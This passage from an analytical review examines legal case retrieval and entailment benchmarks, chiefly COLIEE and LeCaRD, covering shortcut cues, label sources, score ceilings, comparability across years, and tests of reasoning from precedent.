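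Researchers can also change how a system learns. *CFGL-LCR* (2023) proposes counterfactual graph learning, which converts each case into a graph of legal elements, such as crimes and articles of law, and then generates altered training examples. These are meant to teach the system how those elements cause a case to be relevant. In principle, changing only the crime in a case could teach a system that the crime matters and the surrounding wording does not. Cho and colleagues say the method separates causal features from shortcuts. It outperformed earlier systems on two public benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that it avoids shortcuts, because a system that uses them can also score well on an ordinary benchmark. A better test would use cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

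A third approach is to hold a cue constant during evaluation, as Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) did with the criminal charge in Chinese datasets in *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*. They first ranked candidates only by whether they had the same main charge as the query, using BM25 to break ties. On LeCaRDv2, this ranking closed 99.2% of the gap between BM25 and KELLER, the best of the trained systems they tested. Of the candidates with the same charge as the query, 97% were relevant, compared with 22% of those with a different charge.

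KELLER's advantage over BM25 fell from 0.103 to 0.026 in nDCG over the first ten results when the comparison included only candidates with the query's charge. About three-quarters of the advantage therefore came from ranking cases with the right charge first. The remaining quarter is small but probably real, since its confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.043 excludes zero.

The charge is a legally relevant cue, unlike whether a case is a query in COLIEE. LeCaRDv2's grading criteria are based on comparing the legal elements of the crimes, so cases with the same charge should usually be relevant, and a lawyer would start there too. The simple ranking also used the correct charge, which a system normally has to work out from the facts. When Liu and colleagues used predicted charges instead, the ranking closed 76.6% of the gap. But a high score on LeCaRDv2 is mostly evidence that a system can identify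 the crime, and much weaker evidence that it can tell a useful theft case from a less useful one.

The effect also varies between datasets. Ranking by the correct charge closed 84.3% of the gap on the original LeCaRD. On a set of 40 difficult queries from the 2022 Chinese competition, the same method scored lower than the best trained system, so something other than the charge must have contributed to that system's score.

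The same approach would work for COLIEE. Organisers could rescore the leading systems on a collection without query cases or later judgments, with and without each team's remaining rules. Li, Su and colleagues' system is the only one with published figures for each step. Its date filter, exclusion of query cases and cutoff together accounted for 0.033 of its F1 of 0.228, about a seventh.

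## Does COLIEE's paragraph-entailment task come closer to testing reasoning?

COLIEE's Task 2 removes most of these cues, because the organisers supply the right earlier case and systems only have to find the relevant paragraphs in it. Dates, citation counts and the exclusion of query cases can't help a system choose between two paragraphs of the same judgment. But scores still depend on guessing how many paragraphs are correct, and in 2026 one team lost about 21 points by guessing wrong.

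### What "entailment" means here

A system receives a query case with a few passages removed, a short fragment of that case, and a noticed case split into numbered paragraphs. It returns the paragraphs that entail the fragment. Goebel and colleagues report that in the 2023 test the average fragment had 37 words, and the average noticed case had 38 paragraphs of about 105 words each. The score is micro-F1, as in Task 1. The organisers call the fragment a "decision", meaning a conclusion the judge expresses, not the outcome of the case, according to COLIEE's 2024 call for participation.

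In logic, a text entails a statement if the statement cannot be false when the text is true. "Every visa officer must give reasons" and "Ms Chen is a visa officer" together entail "Ms Chen must give reasons". The first sentence alone does not, because it doesn't mention Ms Chen. Precedents usually leave the same gap. If *P* is a paragraph of the earlier case, *F* the facts of the new one and *C* the judge's conclusion, then at best

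$$P\land F\models C,\quad\text{but}\quad P\not\models C$$

A system that applied the logical definition strictly would reject most of the correct paragraphs. (COLIEE's statute tasks, where the best accuracy in 2026 was 96.3%, are closer to logic, since a system decides whether a statement follows from given articles of a code.)

The sample that Kim and colleagues printed in 2018 shows how loose the entailment relation can be. The query case concerns a company that owned two Toronto hotels, and the fragment begins, "The applicant submits that it is unreasonable" to have to produce certain tax documents within 62 days. The correct answer is paragraph 13 of a case about a farmer in Prince Edward Island who also faced a demand for information. That paragraph may well support the hotel owner's argument, but it cannot entail anything about the hotel owner's 62-day deadline. The printed part of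 the fragment also reports one side's argument rather than the judge's conclusion.

Participants describe the relation more loosely than the organisers do. *To Tune or Not To Tune?* (2022), by the 2021 winners, refers to paragraphs "relevant to" the decision. *Billions of Parameters Are Worth More Than In-domain Training Data* (2022), by the 2022 winners, refers to paragraphs that "corroborate with or are relevant to" it. "Supports" is probably the best single word for what the labels record.

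A lawyer checking whether a paragraph supports a conclusion would also want the facts of the new case. The competition provides them, but leading systems often leave them out at the last step. For example, the prompt that Nguyen and colleagues used to win in 2025 contained only the fragment and the candidate paragraphs.

### Who chose the correct paragraphs?

The organisers do not say who chose the correct paragraphs, or how. Kim and colleagues call the 2018 data "annotated" without naming the annotators. They mention two legal experts, but those experts checked the candidate cases for Task 1. The later overviews and the 2024 call describe the files and the scoring, but not where the labels came from.

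The labels may come from the judges' own references, such as "at para. 27". Rampisela and colleagues state that they built their European dataset this way. A label would then mean that the judge pointed to the paragraph, and nobody would have checked whether it entails the fragment. If annotators chose the paragraphs instead, the labels depend on the annotators' instructions and how often they agreed. Kim and colleagues wrote that even humans have difficulty choosing the right paragraph, but they published no agreement rate or human score.

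Every unlabelled paragraph counts as wrong, even one that repeats the rule in a labelled paragraph, so missing labels can lower scores here as they do in Task 1.

### Why the winning scores moved so much

The best F1 was 0.7456 in 2023, 0.3195 in 2025 and 0.4899 in 2026. Over the same years, the average number of correct paragraphs per fragment rose from 1.2 to 2.94, which makes it much harder for a system that returns only one paragraph per fragment to score well.

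The 2026 test had 100 fragments and 294 correct paragraphs. A system that returns one paragraph per fragment can find at most 100 of them, so its F1 cannot exceed

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct}}{\text{returned}+\text{all correct paragraphs}}=\frac{2\times100}{100+294}=0.508$$

Its precision would be perfect, but its recall would be only 0.34. The table gives the same ceiling for the other years.

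| Test | Correct paragraphs per fragment | Ceiling with one answer each | Winner's precision | Winner's recall | Winner's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.17 | 0.922 | 0.7500 | 0.6410 | 0.6912 |
| 2022 | 1.18 | 0.917 | 0.6964 | 0.6610 | 0.6783 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 0.909 | 0.7870 | 0.7083 | 0.7456 |
| 2024 | 1.47 | 0.810 | 0.6364 | 0.6667 | 0.6512 |
| 2025 | 1.81 (calculated) | 0.712 | 0.3788 | 0.2762 | 0.3195 |
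| 2026 | 2.94 | 0.508 | 0.4501 | 0.5374 | 0.4899 |

The 2025 figure assumes 100 fragments, as in the other years shown. The published recall figures imply 181 correct paragraphs in total.

The number of paragraphs a system returned already mattered in 2024. In *Overview of Benchmark Datasets and Methods for the Legal Information Extraction/Entailment Competition*, Goebel, Kano and colleagues count 65 fragments with one correct paragraph that year, 25 with two, eight with three and two with four. The winner, AMHR, and the runner-up, CAPTAIN, both used monoT5, a reranker first trained on web searches. AMHR also returned its second choice when that paragraph's score was close enough to the first's. It had lower precision than CAPTAIN (0.64 against 0.73) but found 98 correct paragraphs to CAPTAIN's 83.

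The fall in 2025 must also have another cause, because the winning score dropped by 0.43 between 2023 and 2025 while the ceiling dropped by only 0.20. Precision also halved, even though extra correct paragraphs should make each guess more likely to be right. Weaker systems are an unlikely explanation, since CAPTAIN, which won in 2023 with 0.7456, scored 0.1882 in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues (team NOWJ) do not discuss the fall.

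Precision recovered in 2026. NOWJ entered similar systems in both years, using BM25 and monoT5 to shortlist paragraphs and the language model QwQ-32B to make the final selection. Their precision was 0.298 in 2025 and, as Ngo and colleagues report, 0.703 in 2026. The team changed other details, including the prompt, and the larger number of correct paragraphs would have helped. But that number rose only 1.6-fold, while precision rose 2.4-fold. The 2025 test was probably unusual, with harder fragments or less consistent labels.

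So most of the change since 2023 seems to come from the data. It is unclear why the number of correct paragraphs rose. Judges may have relied on longer passages in the newer cases, or the labelers may have applied a looser standard, in which case "entails" no longer means quite what it did in 2023.

### Team DU's prompt

Alshehri and colleagues, who competed as Team DU, used BM25 and two rerankers to reduce the noticed case to 20 paragraphs. They then gave a language model the fragment, those paragraphs and, in two of their three runs, three solved examples from the training data, and instructed it to select at most one paragraph. This limit was reasonable because 80% of the fragments in the development data had exactly one correct paragraph, and the average was 1.22 per fragment. COLIEE's 2024 call also describes the task as finding "a specific paragraph", although the submission rules allow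 several.

The run using only DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.764 in development and 0.338 on the test, where 95% of the fragments had more than one correct paragraph. It missed 230 of the 294 correct paragraphs. Alshehri and colleagues explain these misses. The numbers of fragments below are calculated from the run's precision and recall.

| What the system did | Fragments (calculated) | Correct paragraphs missed |
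|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct paragraph, but could not return the others | 64 | 122 |
| Chose a wrong paragraph | 21 | 61 |
| Chose nothing | 15 | 47 |

After the competition, Alshehri and colleagues changed their instruction so that it asked for all paragraphs that entail the fragment. Their best F1 rose from 0.343 to 0.555, well above the winner's 0.4899. They say that every other component was identical, but the two best results appear to combine the language models in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 with solved examples provides a cleaner comparison, and its F1 also rose by about 21 points, from 0.338 to 0.549.

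Team DU scored 0.555 after the organisers had released the answers, when it knew that most fragments had more than one correct answer, so this was not a fair win over the other teams. The result is still very informative as an experiment, because the models, and therefore their grasp of the law, were the same before and after. Anyone who compared the two scores without seeing the prompts would wrongly conclude that the second system understood precedent far better.

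A lawyer would also give a longer answer if asked for every supporting paragraph instead of the best one. Choosing the additional paragraphs requires further judgement, and the models were less reliable at it. The 0.555 version returned about 154 more paragraphs than the submitted DeepSeek-V3 run and found 84 more correct ones, so about 55% of the additional choices were right, compared with 75% of the original ones.

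Alshehri and colleagues attribute the whole drop in score from development to test to the number of correct paragraphs, but a rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of it. If the system returned one paragraph for every development fragment, its score of 0.764 means it was right on about 85% of them. On the test it was right on 64%, even though it had more correct paragraphs to choose from. At 85% it would have scored about 0.43 on the test, so the number of correct paragraphs accounts for about 33 of the 43 points. The rest may reflect harder test fragments, or a development score that was too high to be representative, since the team chose this run partly because it did well on the development data.

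### What high precision shows

The paragraphs the language models chose were usually correct, even though their F1 scores were low. The DeepSeek-V3 run had a precision of 0.753, and NOWJ's three runs in 2026 ranged from 0.703 to 0.760. If the noticed cases were about as long as in 2023, a random paragraph would have been correct about 8% of the time. This high precision is the best evidence in Task 2 that the models identify real support, and a simple failure to understand the texts probably doesn't explain the low scores.

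NOWJ's recall was only 0.25 to 0.32. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the models applied overly strict criteria and that BM25 may have removed relevant paragraphs worded differently from the fragment. Judging from the published figures, the three runs returned 96, 118 and 135 paragraphs for the 100 fragments, so they too gave about one answer per fragment.

The third run does not match its description. Ngo and colleagues say it kept a paragraph only if both language models used in the other two runs accepted it. But it returned more paragraphs than either of those runs, which is impossible if it simply kept the ones they had in common. The result therefore isn't evidence that agreement between two models makes a choice more reliable.

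High precision would be stronger evidence of reasoning if simpler methods could not achieve it. The organisers say they used some examples to confirm that search techniques alone cannot identify the correct paragraph, but the results of their own competition suggest otherwise. In their overview of the 2021 competition, Rabelo, Goebel and colleagues list a run using BM25, a word-matching method, with an F1 of 0.5806. With 117 correct paragraphs in that test, this is exactly the score of a system that returns one paragraph per fragment and is right 63 times out of 100. The winning system was right 75 times out of 100. Neural models therefore improved on word matching, but word matching alone found most of the answers.

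A year later, another BM25 run found 99 of the 118 correct paragraphs (84%), according to the figures in Kim and colleagues' 2022 summary. Its precision of 0.198 implies that it returned five paragraphs per fragment. Choosing five paragraphs at random from a case of about 33 would have found only 15% of the correct ones. A more capable system would therefore mostly have to choose among a few paragraphs that share the fragment's vocabulary.

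Even that choice may not require much legal training. The 2022 winners used versions of monoT5 trained to match web searches with passages, with no training on legal entailment. The larger version alone scored 0.6757, close to the winning combination's 0.6783. It may have learned to recognise support in general, which is part of legal reasoning, but it did so by learning to judge relevance.

A precision of 0.75 in 2026 is hard to interpret because neither Team DU nor NOWJ reports a BM25 score on the same test. That test had nearly three correct paragraphs per fragment, so BM25's first choice could also have been right more often than in 2021.

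Judgments could supply a harder test, because judges often repeat an argument before rejecting it. Suppose the fragment is "The officer did not have to offer a second interview". One paragraph of the noticed case reads, "The applicant submits that the officer had to offer a second interview." Another reads, "Fairness required only that he know the officer's concerns and have a chance to answer them." The first shares far more words with the fragment, but only the second supports it. Organisers could report precision separately for fragments with a decoy like the first paragraph. If BM25's precision fell on these fragments and the language models' precision did not, there would be much stronger evidence that the models recognise support.

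## Can scores be compared across years, test sets and papers?

Readers can safely compare two COLIEE scores if they come from the same test and scoring method. Comparisons across years are much less reliable. Task 2's winning scores have shifted since 2023 mostly because the data changed, and Task 1's scores have shifted even more.

### The winning scores in Task 1

| Year | Best F1 | Test queries | Noticed cases per query | Chance that a random candidate is correct |
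|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.6546 | 59 | 10.66 | 5.3% |
| 2019 | 0.5764 | 61 | 5.41 | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 0.6774 | 130 | 4.89 | 2.4% |
| 2021 | 0.1917 | 250 | 3.60 | – |
| 2022 | 0.3715 | 300 | 4.21 | 0.27% |
| 2023 | 0.3001 | 319 | 2.69 | 0.20% |
| 2024 | 0.4432 | 400 | 3.91 (calculated) | – |
| 2025 | 0.3353, later 0.3604 | 400 | 4.40 | 0.24% |
| 2026 | 0.4220 | 400 | 4.38 (calculated) | 0.24% |

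The 2019 and 2020 figures come from two papers by Rabelo, Kim and colleagues, *A Summary of the COLIEE 2019 Competition* and *COLIEE 2020* respectively. The 2024 scores come from the University of Alberta's *task1 results*. Scores fell sharply in 2021 with the move to one shared collection.

Scores also changed between years when the format stayed the same. The team JNLP won in both 2018 and 2019 with related methods, but its score fell by 0.078. The 2019 queries had half as many noticed cases among their 200 candidates as the 2018 queries, which probably explains much of the fall. Some early scores also didn't depend on the content of the judgments. In 2019 the team CACJ used only the header of each case. Its run found 58% of the noticed cases, more than any other run, although only 21% of the cases it returned were correct.

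The COLIEE organisers did not run the same simple method on every test set, so no baseline shows how much the difficulty changed. Their 2018 baseline counted shared words and scored 0.3219. In 2019 they used a neural text encoder and reported its result as 0.3560, but their results table lists that figure as its precision. Its F1 was 0.3443. The 2020 overview repeats 0.3560 for a different test set, so someone probably copied the number from the year before. The 2022 and 2023 overviews give no baseline for Task 1.

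Other papers supply a few substitutes. Tang and colleagues tested E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose embedding model, on the 2022 and 2023 tests. Ngo and colleagues used the same model in 2026, and a score for five cases per query can be calculated from its published recall.

| System | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official winner | 0.3715 | 0.3001 | 0.4220 |
| E5-Mistral, five cases per query | 0.232 | 0.208 | 0.309 (calculated) |
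| BM25, five cases per query | 0.194 | 0.214 | – |
| UA, best run | 0.3715 | 0.2555 | – |

Between 2023 and 2026 the winning score rose by 0.122, and the score of E5-Mistral, used without training on COLIEE, rose by 0.101. Much of the apparent progress may therefore come from an easier test or from better use of the same model. Returning five cases per query limited the score unusually severely in 2023, when even a perfect ranking would have scored only 0.70, compared with 0.93 in 2026. Ngo and colleagues also split each judgment into chunks and filtered the candidates, steps that Tang and colleagues do not describe for E5-Mistral.

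UA's systems and BM25 give conflicting evidence about whether the 2022 or 2023 test was harder. The team UA entered systems in both years that the organisers describe in almost the same words. Its best run fell from first place to eleventh and its score dropped by 0.116, which suggests that the 2023 test was harder. BM25's score rose, which suggests that the 2023 test was easier. A test can be harder for one kind of system and easier for another, so no single correction would make the years comparable.

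Systems probably improved. JNLP's best score rose from 0.2604 in 2023 to 0.3246, 0.3353 and 0.4126 in the next three years, while the winning score went up and down. But the tests also changed in those years, so JNLP's scores can't show how much of the rise came from better systems.

### Two scores for the 2025 winner

JNLP won again in 2025 (JAIST, 2025). Participants give its score as 0.3353, while the organisers give it as 0.3604 in a later journal article. The second figure is 7.5% higher. Scores rose by 5 to 10% after the organisers removed duplicate files, so the two figures are almost certainly the same result before and after the removal.

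The lower score is more comparable to the 2026 scores, which come from the competition itself. The 0.025 difference is also larger than the 0.021 gap between the 2024 and 2026 winners. Removing duplicates from those two tests could change which year had the higher score.

### From 0.311 in validation to 0.177 on the test

Cho and colleagues expected their system to score 0.311 in 2026. They based this estimate on cross-validation, in which a team trains on four-fifths of the queries, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every query has been tested. Their best official run scored 0.177 and came 35th out of 54.

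These two figures come from different versions of the system. The team submitted three runs, each with its own threshold (the score a candidate must reach before the system returns it).

| Run | Threshold | Cross-validation F1 | Test F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.547 | 0.311 | 0.167 | 46% |
| Recall | 0.400 | 0.285 | 0.177 | 38% |
| Precision | 0.700 | 0.273 | 0.131 | 52% |

Cho and colleagues first suspected three causes, and later went back to test them.

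**The first search missed too many cases.** Only 57.8% of the noticed cases for the training queries were among the first search's 200 candidates. This limits the score, but it did so in cross-validation too, so it can't explain the fall unless the search missed a larger share of cases on the test. It may well have missed a smaller share, because 200 candidates make up much more of the smaller test collection. When the team summarised its new tests, it dropped this explanation and suggested instead that the test queries were unlike the training queries.

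To check that, the researchers converted all the queries into vectors and measured how close each one was to its five nearest training queries. The average closeness was 0.823 for training queries and 0.829 for test queries, so the test queries were slightly more typical, if anything. A second embedding model gave 0.798 for both groups. This rules out a large difference in the query texts as these models represent them, but the check did not cover the candidates.

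**Citation practice changed over time.** The team put the training queries in order, split them into four groups, and tested each group with a system trained on the other three. The F1 scores were 0.327, 0.330, 0.344 and 0.349, a much smaller range than the drop in F1 on the test.

However, the order came from the file numbers, which Cho and colleagues treat as chronological. One of their own examples makes this doubtful. If the numbers followed dates, file 000002 would be among the oldest, but it quotes a 2005 judgment, so it dates from 2005 or later. COLIEE's 2018 sample already included judgments from 1993 and 1994. If the numbers follow some other order, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time.

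**The threshold may have been too strict.** During training, the team had added the noticed cases that the first search missed to the candidate lists. This does not happen in a real test, so scores there could be lower and fewer cases would pass the threshold. The researchers repeated the experiment without the added cases, choosing a threshold on 200 queries and applying it to 401 others, which gave an F1 of 0.345. The best possible threshold for those 401 queries would have given 0.352, so not knowing it in advance lowered F1 by only 0.007.

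None of the suspected causes reproduced the fall. Cho and colleagues say this narrows the explanations without refuting any of them, because they did not have the official answers. Other teams apparently did, because Ngo and colleagues publish their recall on the 2026 test at eight list lengths, and Alshehri and colleagues scored an improved system on it after the competition. Someone with those answers could examine the failures directly.

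### Was the collection to blame?

The main remaining possible cause is the collection of candidates. Cho and colleagues say they validated their system on a "training corpus" of 9,556 documents, whereas the official test used 1,848. But Alshehri and colleagues give the size of the training collection as 7,708, and adding the 1,848 test documents makes 9,556, so the "training corpus" evidently combines both collections.

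The mix-up does not mean that the test answers leaked. For a training query, the test files were mostly extra wrong candidates, which would have made validation slightly harder. But the mix-up matters for the explanation, because the training collection itself is about four times the size of the test collection, not five.

A smaller collection should also normally raise a system's score, not lower it, because there are fewer wrong candidates to reject. The change could still harm a system that had learned to recognise good candidates in the larger collection. For example, one of the system's features is the difference between a candidate's BM25 score and the average for the 200 candidates. Suppose a candidate scores 100 and the average is 80 in the large collection. In the small one, the 200 candidates include more poor matches, so the average might be 60. The difference would then double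 from 20 to 40, even though the query case and the candidate are the same.

Alshehri and colleagues faced the same change of collection, but their score fell by only 12%, from 0.357 at its highest in development to 0.314 in their best official run. A smaller collection therefore does not by itself cause a fall of more than 40%. If it caused the fall for Cho and colleagues, it must have affected something particular to their system.

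Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The 0.345 from the threshold experiment leaves out the noticed cases that never reached the candidate lists, and COLIEE's formula gives 0.266 instead. If the cross-validation score left out such cases too, COLIEE's formula would turn 0.311 into about 0.219:

$$F_1\approx\frac{2\times1287}{3497+8251}=0.219$$

With 1,287 correct answers, the published precision and recall would imply 3,497 returned cases. The same run scored 0.167 on the test, so nearly two-thirds of the drop in its score would disappear.

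The paper does not make clear which count the 0.311 is based on. If that count included every noticed case, the system returned about 3.0 cases per query in validation and 3.3 on the test, while precision fell from 0.368 to 0.195. The threshold would then have let through a similar number of cases in both, and the problem would be which cases the system ranked highest.

### Faults that looked like findings

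Cho and colleagues also describe faults in their own experiments that had produced convincing results. Their first test of the threshold showed a loss of 0.188, which seemed to confirm their suspicion. But they had chosen the threshold using scores from one set of models and applied it to the scores of a model trained differently. This is like setting a pass mark from one examiner's marks and applying it to a stricter examiner's. When they used the same model for both steps, the loss fell to 0.007.

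A second fault sharply lowered the dense retrieval score. The embedding model takes its vector from the last position in a text, where there should be an end marker. The program left the marker out, so the vector came from the last word instead. In the first run, only 4.3% of the noticed cases were among the first 200 results. On a sample of 50 queries, adding the marker raised the figure from 4.6% to 50.6%. The rest of the improvement, to 61.1% over all the queries, came from increasing the length of text the model could process. A team that stopped after the first run could have reported that dense retrieval does not work on judgments.

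The third fault was claiming that the test data differed from the training data without running an experiment that could have shown otherwise. When the researchers compared the vectors to measure the difference, they found none. The fourth fault, the leak from each query's own citations, turned a small gain into a loss of 0.18. Three of the four faults supported something the team already believed, which is probably why nobody caught them sooner.

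The best of the corrected results may also be partly luck, because the team compared many versions of the system on the same 401 queries. Changing only the random settings moved F1 by 0.006 to 0.009, so the team treats smaller differences as unresolved unless they hold up when both versions use the same random settings.

### How the same method gets different scores

The two BM25 scores on the 2026 training data, 0.033 and 0.165, probably differ mainly because Cho and colleagues returned about 50 cases per query, while Alshehri and colleagues returned only five.

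Scores can differ even on the same official test. Tang and colleagues report 0.194 for BM25 on the 2022 test, but the official results that Kim and colleagues published that year list a run named after BM25 at 0.2923. The team behind that run, LeiBi, first cut each query to its most informative sentences or phrases. Tang and colleagues call their own system, which scored 0.270, state of the art. It beats every other method in their table, but the table omits the official submissions, among which it would have ranked twelfth.

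In the official 2024 results, a BM25 run called "captain_bm25" had an even stranger score of 0.0019, which works out to three correct cases out of roughly 1,600 returned. Random guessing would do about as well, so the file was almost certainly faulty, perhaps because its case numbers did not match. Another team, UBCS, found 72% of the noticed cases, compared with the winner's 39%, but scored less than 0.03 because it returned about 200 cases per query.

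Alshehri and colleagues describe the official measure as F1 with exactly five cases returned per query. COLIEE doesn't set a number, and both Ngo and colleagues and Cho and colleagues submitted lists of varying length. Returning five cases is reasonable when noticed cases average 4.4 per query, but the results shouldn't be compared directly with those from lists of varying length.

Recall has the same problem. In their first search, Cho and colleagues found 57.8% of the noticed cases by retrieving 200 candidates out of 9,556. Ngo and colleagues found up to 84.6% in theirs, with 200 candidates out of 1,848. Alshehri and colleagues found 99.1%, but their first search combined two lists of 1,000 candidates each, so it may cover as much as a quarter of the training collection.

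The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues compare PromptCase, which rewrites a case as its facts and issues, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On the 2022 test, Qwen3 has the better F1 (23.5% against 18.5%), but PromptCase has the better mean reciprocal rank (35.1% against 26.7%). Mean reciprocal rank depends only on how early the first correct case appears. A query scores 1 if that case is ranked first and 1/3 if it is ranked third. A lawyer who needs one good precedent quickly might prefer PromptCase, while one who needs all the authorities would prefer Qwen3.

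Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal an error. For SAILER, a model built for legal search, the same table gives a precision of 16.6% on the 2022 test. With five cases retrieved for each of 300 queries, that is about 249 correct answers out of 1,263 noticed cases, so recall should be 19.7% and F1 18.0%, but the table lists 15.2% and 14.0%. The corrected F1 would put SAILER almost level with PromptCase instead of 4.5 points behind it.

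Scores for reimplemented competitors require even more caution. Cho and colleagues built simplified versions of two earlier winners and reported 0.119 for the 2024 system and 0.138 for the 2025 one, against 0.311 for their own. The original systems had won with 0.4432 and 0.3353. The simplified 2024 system used some of the original's features, but that year's winning run relied on a word-matching formula and rules for excluding candidates. Cho and colleagues also scored their own system by a different procedure from the other two. On the official 2026 test, JNLP's newer system scored 0.413, more than twice the score of Cho and colleagues' system.

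### Does a good score on LeCaRD carry over to COLIEE?

Ma and colleagues reported an nDCG of 0.922 for SAILER on LeCaRD's human grades, even without their extra training data. On the 2023 COLIEE test, Tang and colleagues reported an nDCG of 0.293 for SAILER's first five results and an F1 of 0.166, below BM25's F1 of 0.214.

SAILER's higher score on LeCaRD than on COLIEE does not show that it handles Chinese criminal law better than Canadian immigration law, because the tasks differ. On LeCaRD, a system reorders a short list that already contains many relevant cases, while on COLIEE it has to find about three relevant cases among 1,335. The benchmarks also differ in language, area of law and the source of their labels.

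To test transfer properly, researchers would train one system on LeCaRD's grades and another on COLIEE's citations, then test both systems on both datasets. They would have to translate the cases or use a multilingual model, and give every query the same number of candidates. If training on lawyers' grades helped a system find the cases that Canadian judges cited, that would suggest the system had learned something about legal relevance that isn't specific to one dataset.

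Rerankers trained on other kinds of search do not always work well for legal case retrieval. When Cho and colleagues replaced their trained reranker with a general-purpose one, nDCG over the first ten results fell from 0.287 to 0.057, well below the 0.176 of the BM25 searches alone. As they conclude, this shows only that this particular replacement failed.

### What the winning score says about current AI

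The 2026 winner's score of 0.4220 is a poor guide to what the best current models could do. The team built its Task 1 system from models with at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Much larger models were openly available, and the same team used one with 235 billion parameters in Task 2. Even a finished system may have room to improve. After the competition, Alshehri and colleagues raised their Task 1 score from 0.314 to 0.346 by doubling the number of decision trees.

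The winning system's own first search also left a lot of room. E5-Mistral's first 50 results contained 70.8% of the noticed cases. If a stronger model had read those 50 cases for each query and picked out exactly the noticed ones, it would have scored

$$F_1=\frac{2\times1\times0.708}{1+0.708}=0.829$$

No reader is likely to reach that score, because judges leave out useful cases and the judgment alone may not reveal which ones. But the calculation shows that the first search did not limit the winner to 0.42. A lawyer's score on the same test would help show how much of the remaining gap comes from the labels, but the organisers' overviews of 2018 to 2020, 2022 and 2023 do not report one.

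When a paper names a frontier model, a different model may have done the searching. For example, Tang and colleagues report an F1 of 28.7% for the 2023 test, but GPT-5 only wrote texts that a smaller model then used to rank the cases, so the 28.7% is not GPT-5's score.

*Thomson* comes closer to testing large models directly. It turns Task 1 into a question that asks the model to name the one or two cases the query probably cites, using text supplied to it. Results on this version can be compared between models that receive the same prompt and text, but not with the official 0.4220, because a COLIEE system has to search a whole collection and decide how many cases to return. The paper's headline tables average several tests into each figure, such as 53.6% for Thomson-1.0-Large and 53.8% for GPT-5.4 in legal information retrieval, so these figures can't be compared with a COLIEE score either.

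A fair test of a frontier model would use the official collection, answer key and scoring formula. It would also need judgments published after the model's training data ended, because Canadian judgments are public and a model trained on the original text could fill in a hidden citation from memory.

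## Do direct tests of reasoning from precedent agree with retrieval scores?

No published study seems to have tested the same systems on both case retrieval and reasoning from precedent, so nobody knows how closely scores on the two are correlated. Researchers have tested reasoning separately, mainly with language models that were given the relevant cases, facts or statutes. In these tests, a model could be very accurate at one step of legal reasoning and unreliable at the next.

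### A standard for reasoning from precedent

To use a precedent soundly, a lawyer or judge has to:

1. identify the legal issue in the new case;
2. extract the ratio decidendi of the earlier case;
3. compare the facts that matter to that ratio;
4. decide whether any differences justify a different result;
5. check whether the earlier court's decisions bind the present one;
6. check whether a later court has overruled the decision.

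In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed doing the second step by identifying which facts the judge treated as material and what the judge decided based on them. The judge's stated reasons matter less, because later courts may follow a decision even if the reasons for it were poor. Goodhart also presumed that facts about person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial unless the judge indicates otherwise, yet these are the details that make two judgments read alike. His method doesn't settle how broadly to describe a material fact, such as the snail in the ginger beer.

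Programs that compared cases by their important facts existed long before language models. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, which generated arguments about trade secrets from facts that strengthen one side. It ranked one precedent as more on point than another if the first shared with the new dispute every fact that the second did, plus at least one more. In the 1990s Vincent Aleven and Ashley built CATO to teach law students to argue with cases. They called these facts factors and linked them to more general legal concerns, so students could argue that two different facts served the same purpose. Factors are still in use, and *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) looks for them inside language models.

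### Two cases that differ by one word

Suppose a bakery showed its recipe to a supermarket during talks about a sale, although the supermarket had rejected a confidentiality agreement. The talks failed, the supermarket sold an identical cake, and a court now has to decide the dispute.

In the first precedent, the cake case, the bakery won. The description is the same except that the supermarket had "signed" the agreement, so the two texts share 29 of their 30 words.

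The second precedent, the valve case, reads: "An inventor described a valve while bargaining with a manufacturer, which would not promise secrecy and later copied the design." The manufacturer won. The description shares only the words "a", "an", "and" and "the" with the new case.

| Factor | Favours | New case | Cake case | Valve case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner revealed the secret in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
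| The defendant's product is identical | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant agreed to keep the secret | Plaintiff | No | Yes | No |

The two precedents are equally on point by HYPO's measure, because each shares the same two factors with the new case. But the supermarket can distinguish the cake case, because the new case lacks the agreement that helped the bakery win. It doesn't need to distinguish the valve case, which supports its side.

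A word-matching search will rank the cake case far above the valve case. Returning the cake case is correct, because the bakery will rely on it and the supermarket's lawyer has to answer it. The judge may well cite both cases. The lawyer also needs to know which side each case helps, which a retrieval score doesn't measure.

### What the two benchmarks test

Neither COLIEE's case-retrieval task nor CAIL2019-SCM fully tests any of the six steps.

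| Step | COLIEE Task 1 | CAIL2019-SCM |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the issue | Partly tested: a shared issue helps to find cited cases, but the query usually states it | Partly tested: the system sees only facts, and the labels may not depend on the issue |
| Extract the ratio | Untested: the answer is a whole case | Untested: the system does not receive the courts' reasons |
| Compare important facts | Partly tested: judges cite some cases for their facts and others for a rule | Partly tested: lawyers compared the cases, but without a published definition of similarity |
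| Weigh differences | Untested: a distinguished case counts the same as one the judge followed | Partly tested: the lawyers had to weigh differences, but the labels omit their reasons |
| Check the court's authority | Untested: all noticed cases count equally | Untested |
| Check for overruling | Untested: a noticed case counts even if a later court has overruled it | Untested |

### Can language models distinguish cases?

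The most direct test of the third and fourth steps comes from Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, a team that includes Ashley and Matthias Grabmair. They generated 253 pairs of trade-secret cases for each of three tasks. Each case was a list of four CATO factors, and the precedent also had a winner. If *F*<sub>1</sub> is the set of factors in the new case and *F*<sub>2</sub> the set in the precedent, the distinctions are

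$$D=\{f\in F_2\setminus F_1: f\text{ favours the precedent's winner}\}\cup\{f\in F_1\setminus F_2: f\text{ favours the precedent's loser}\}$$

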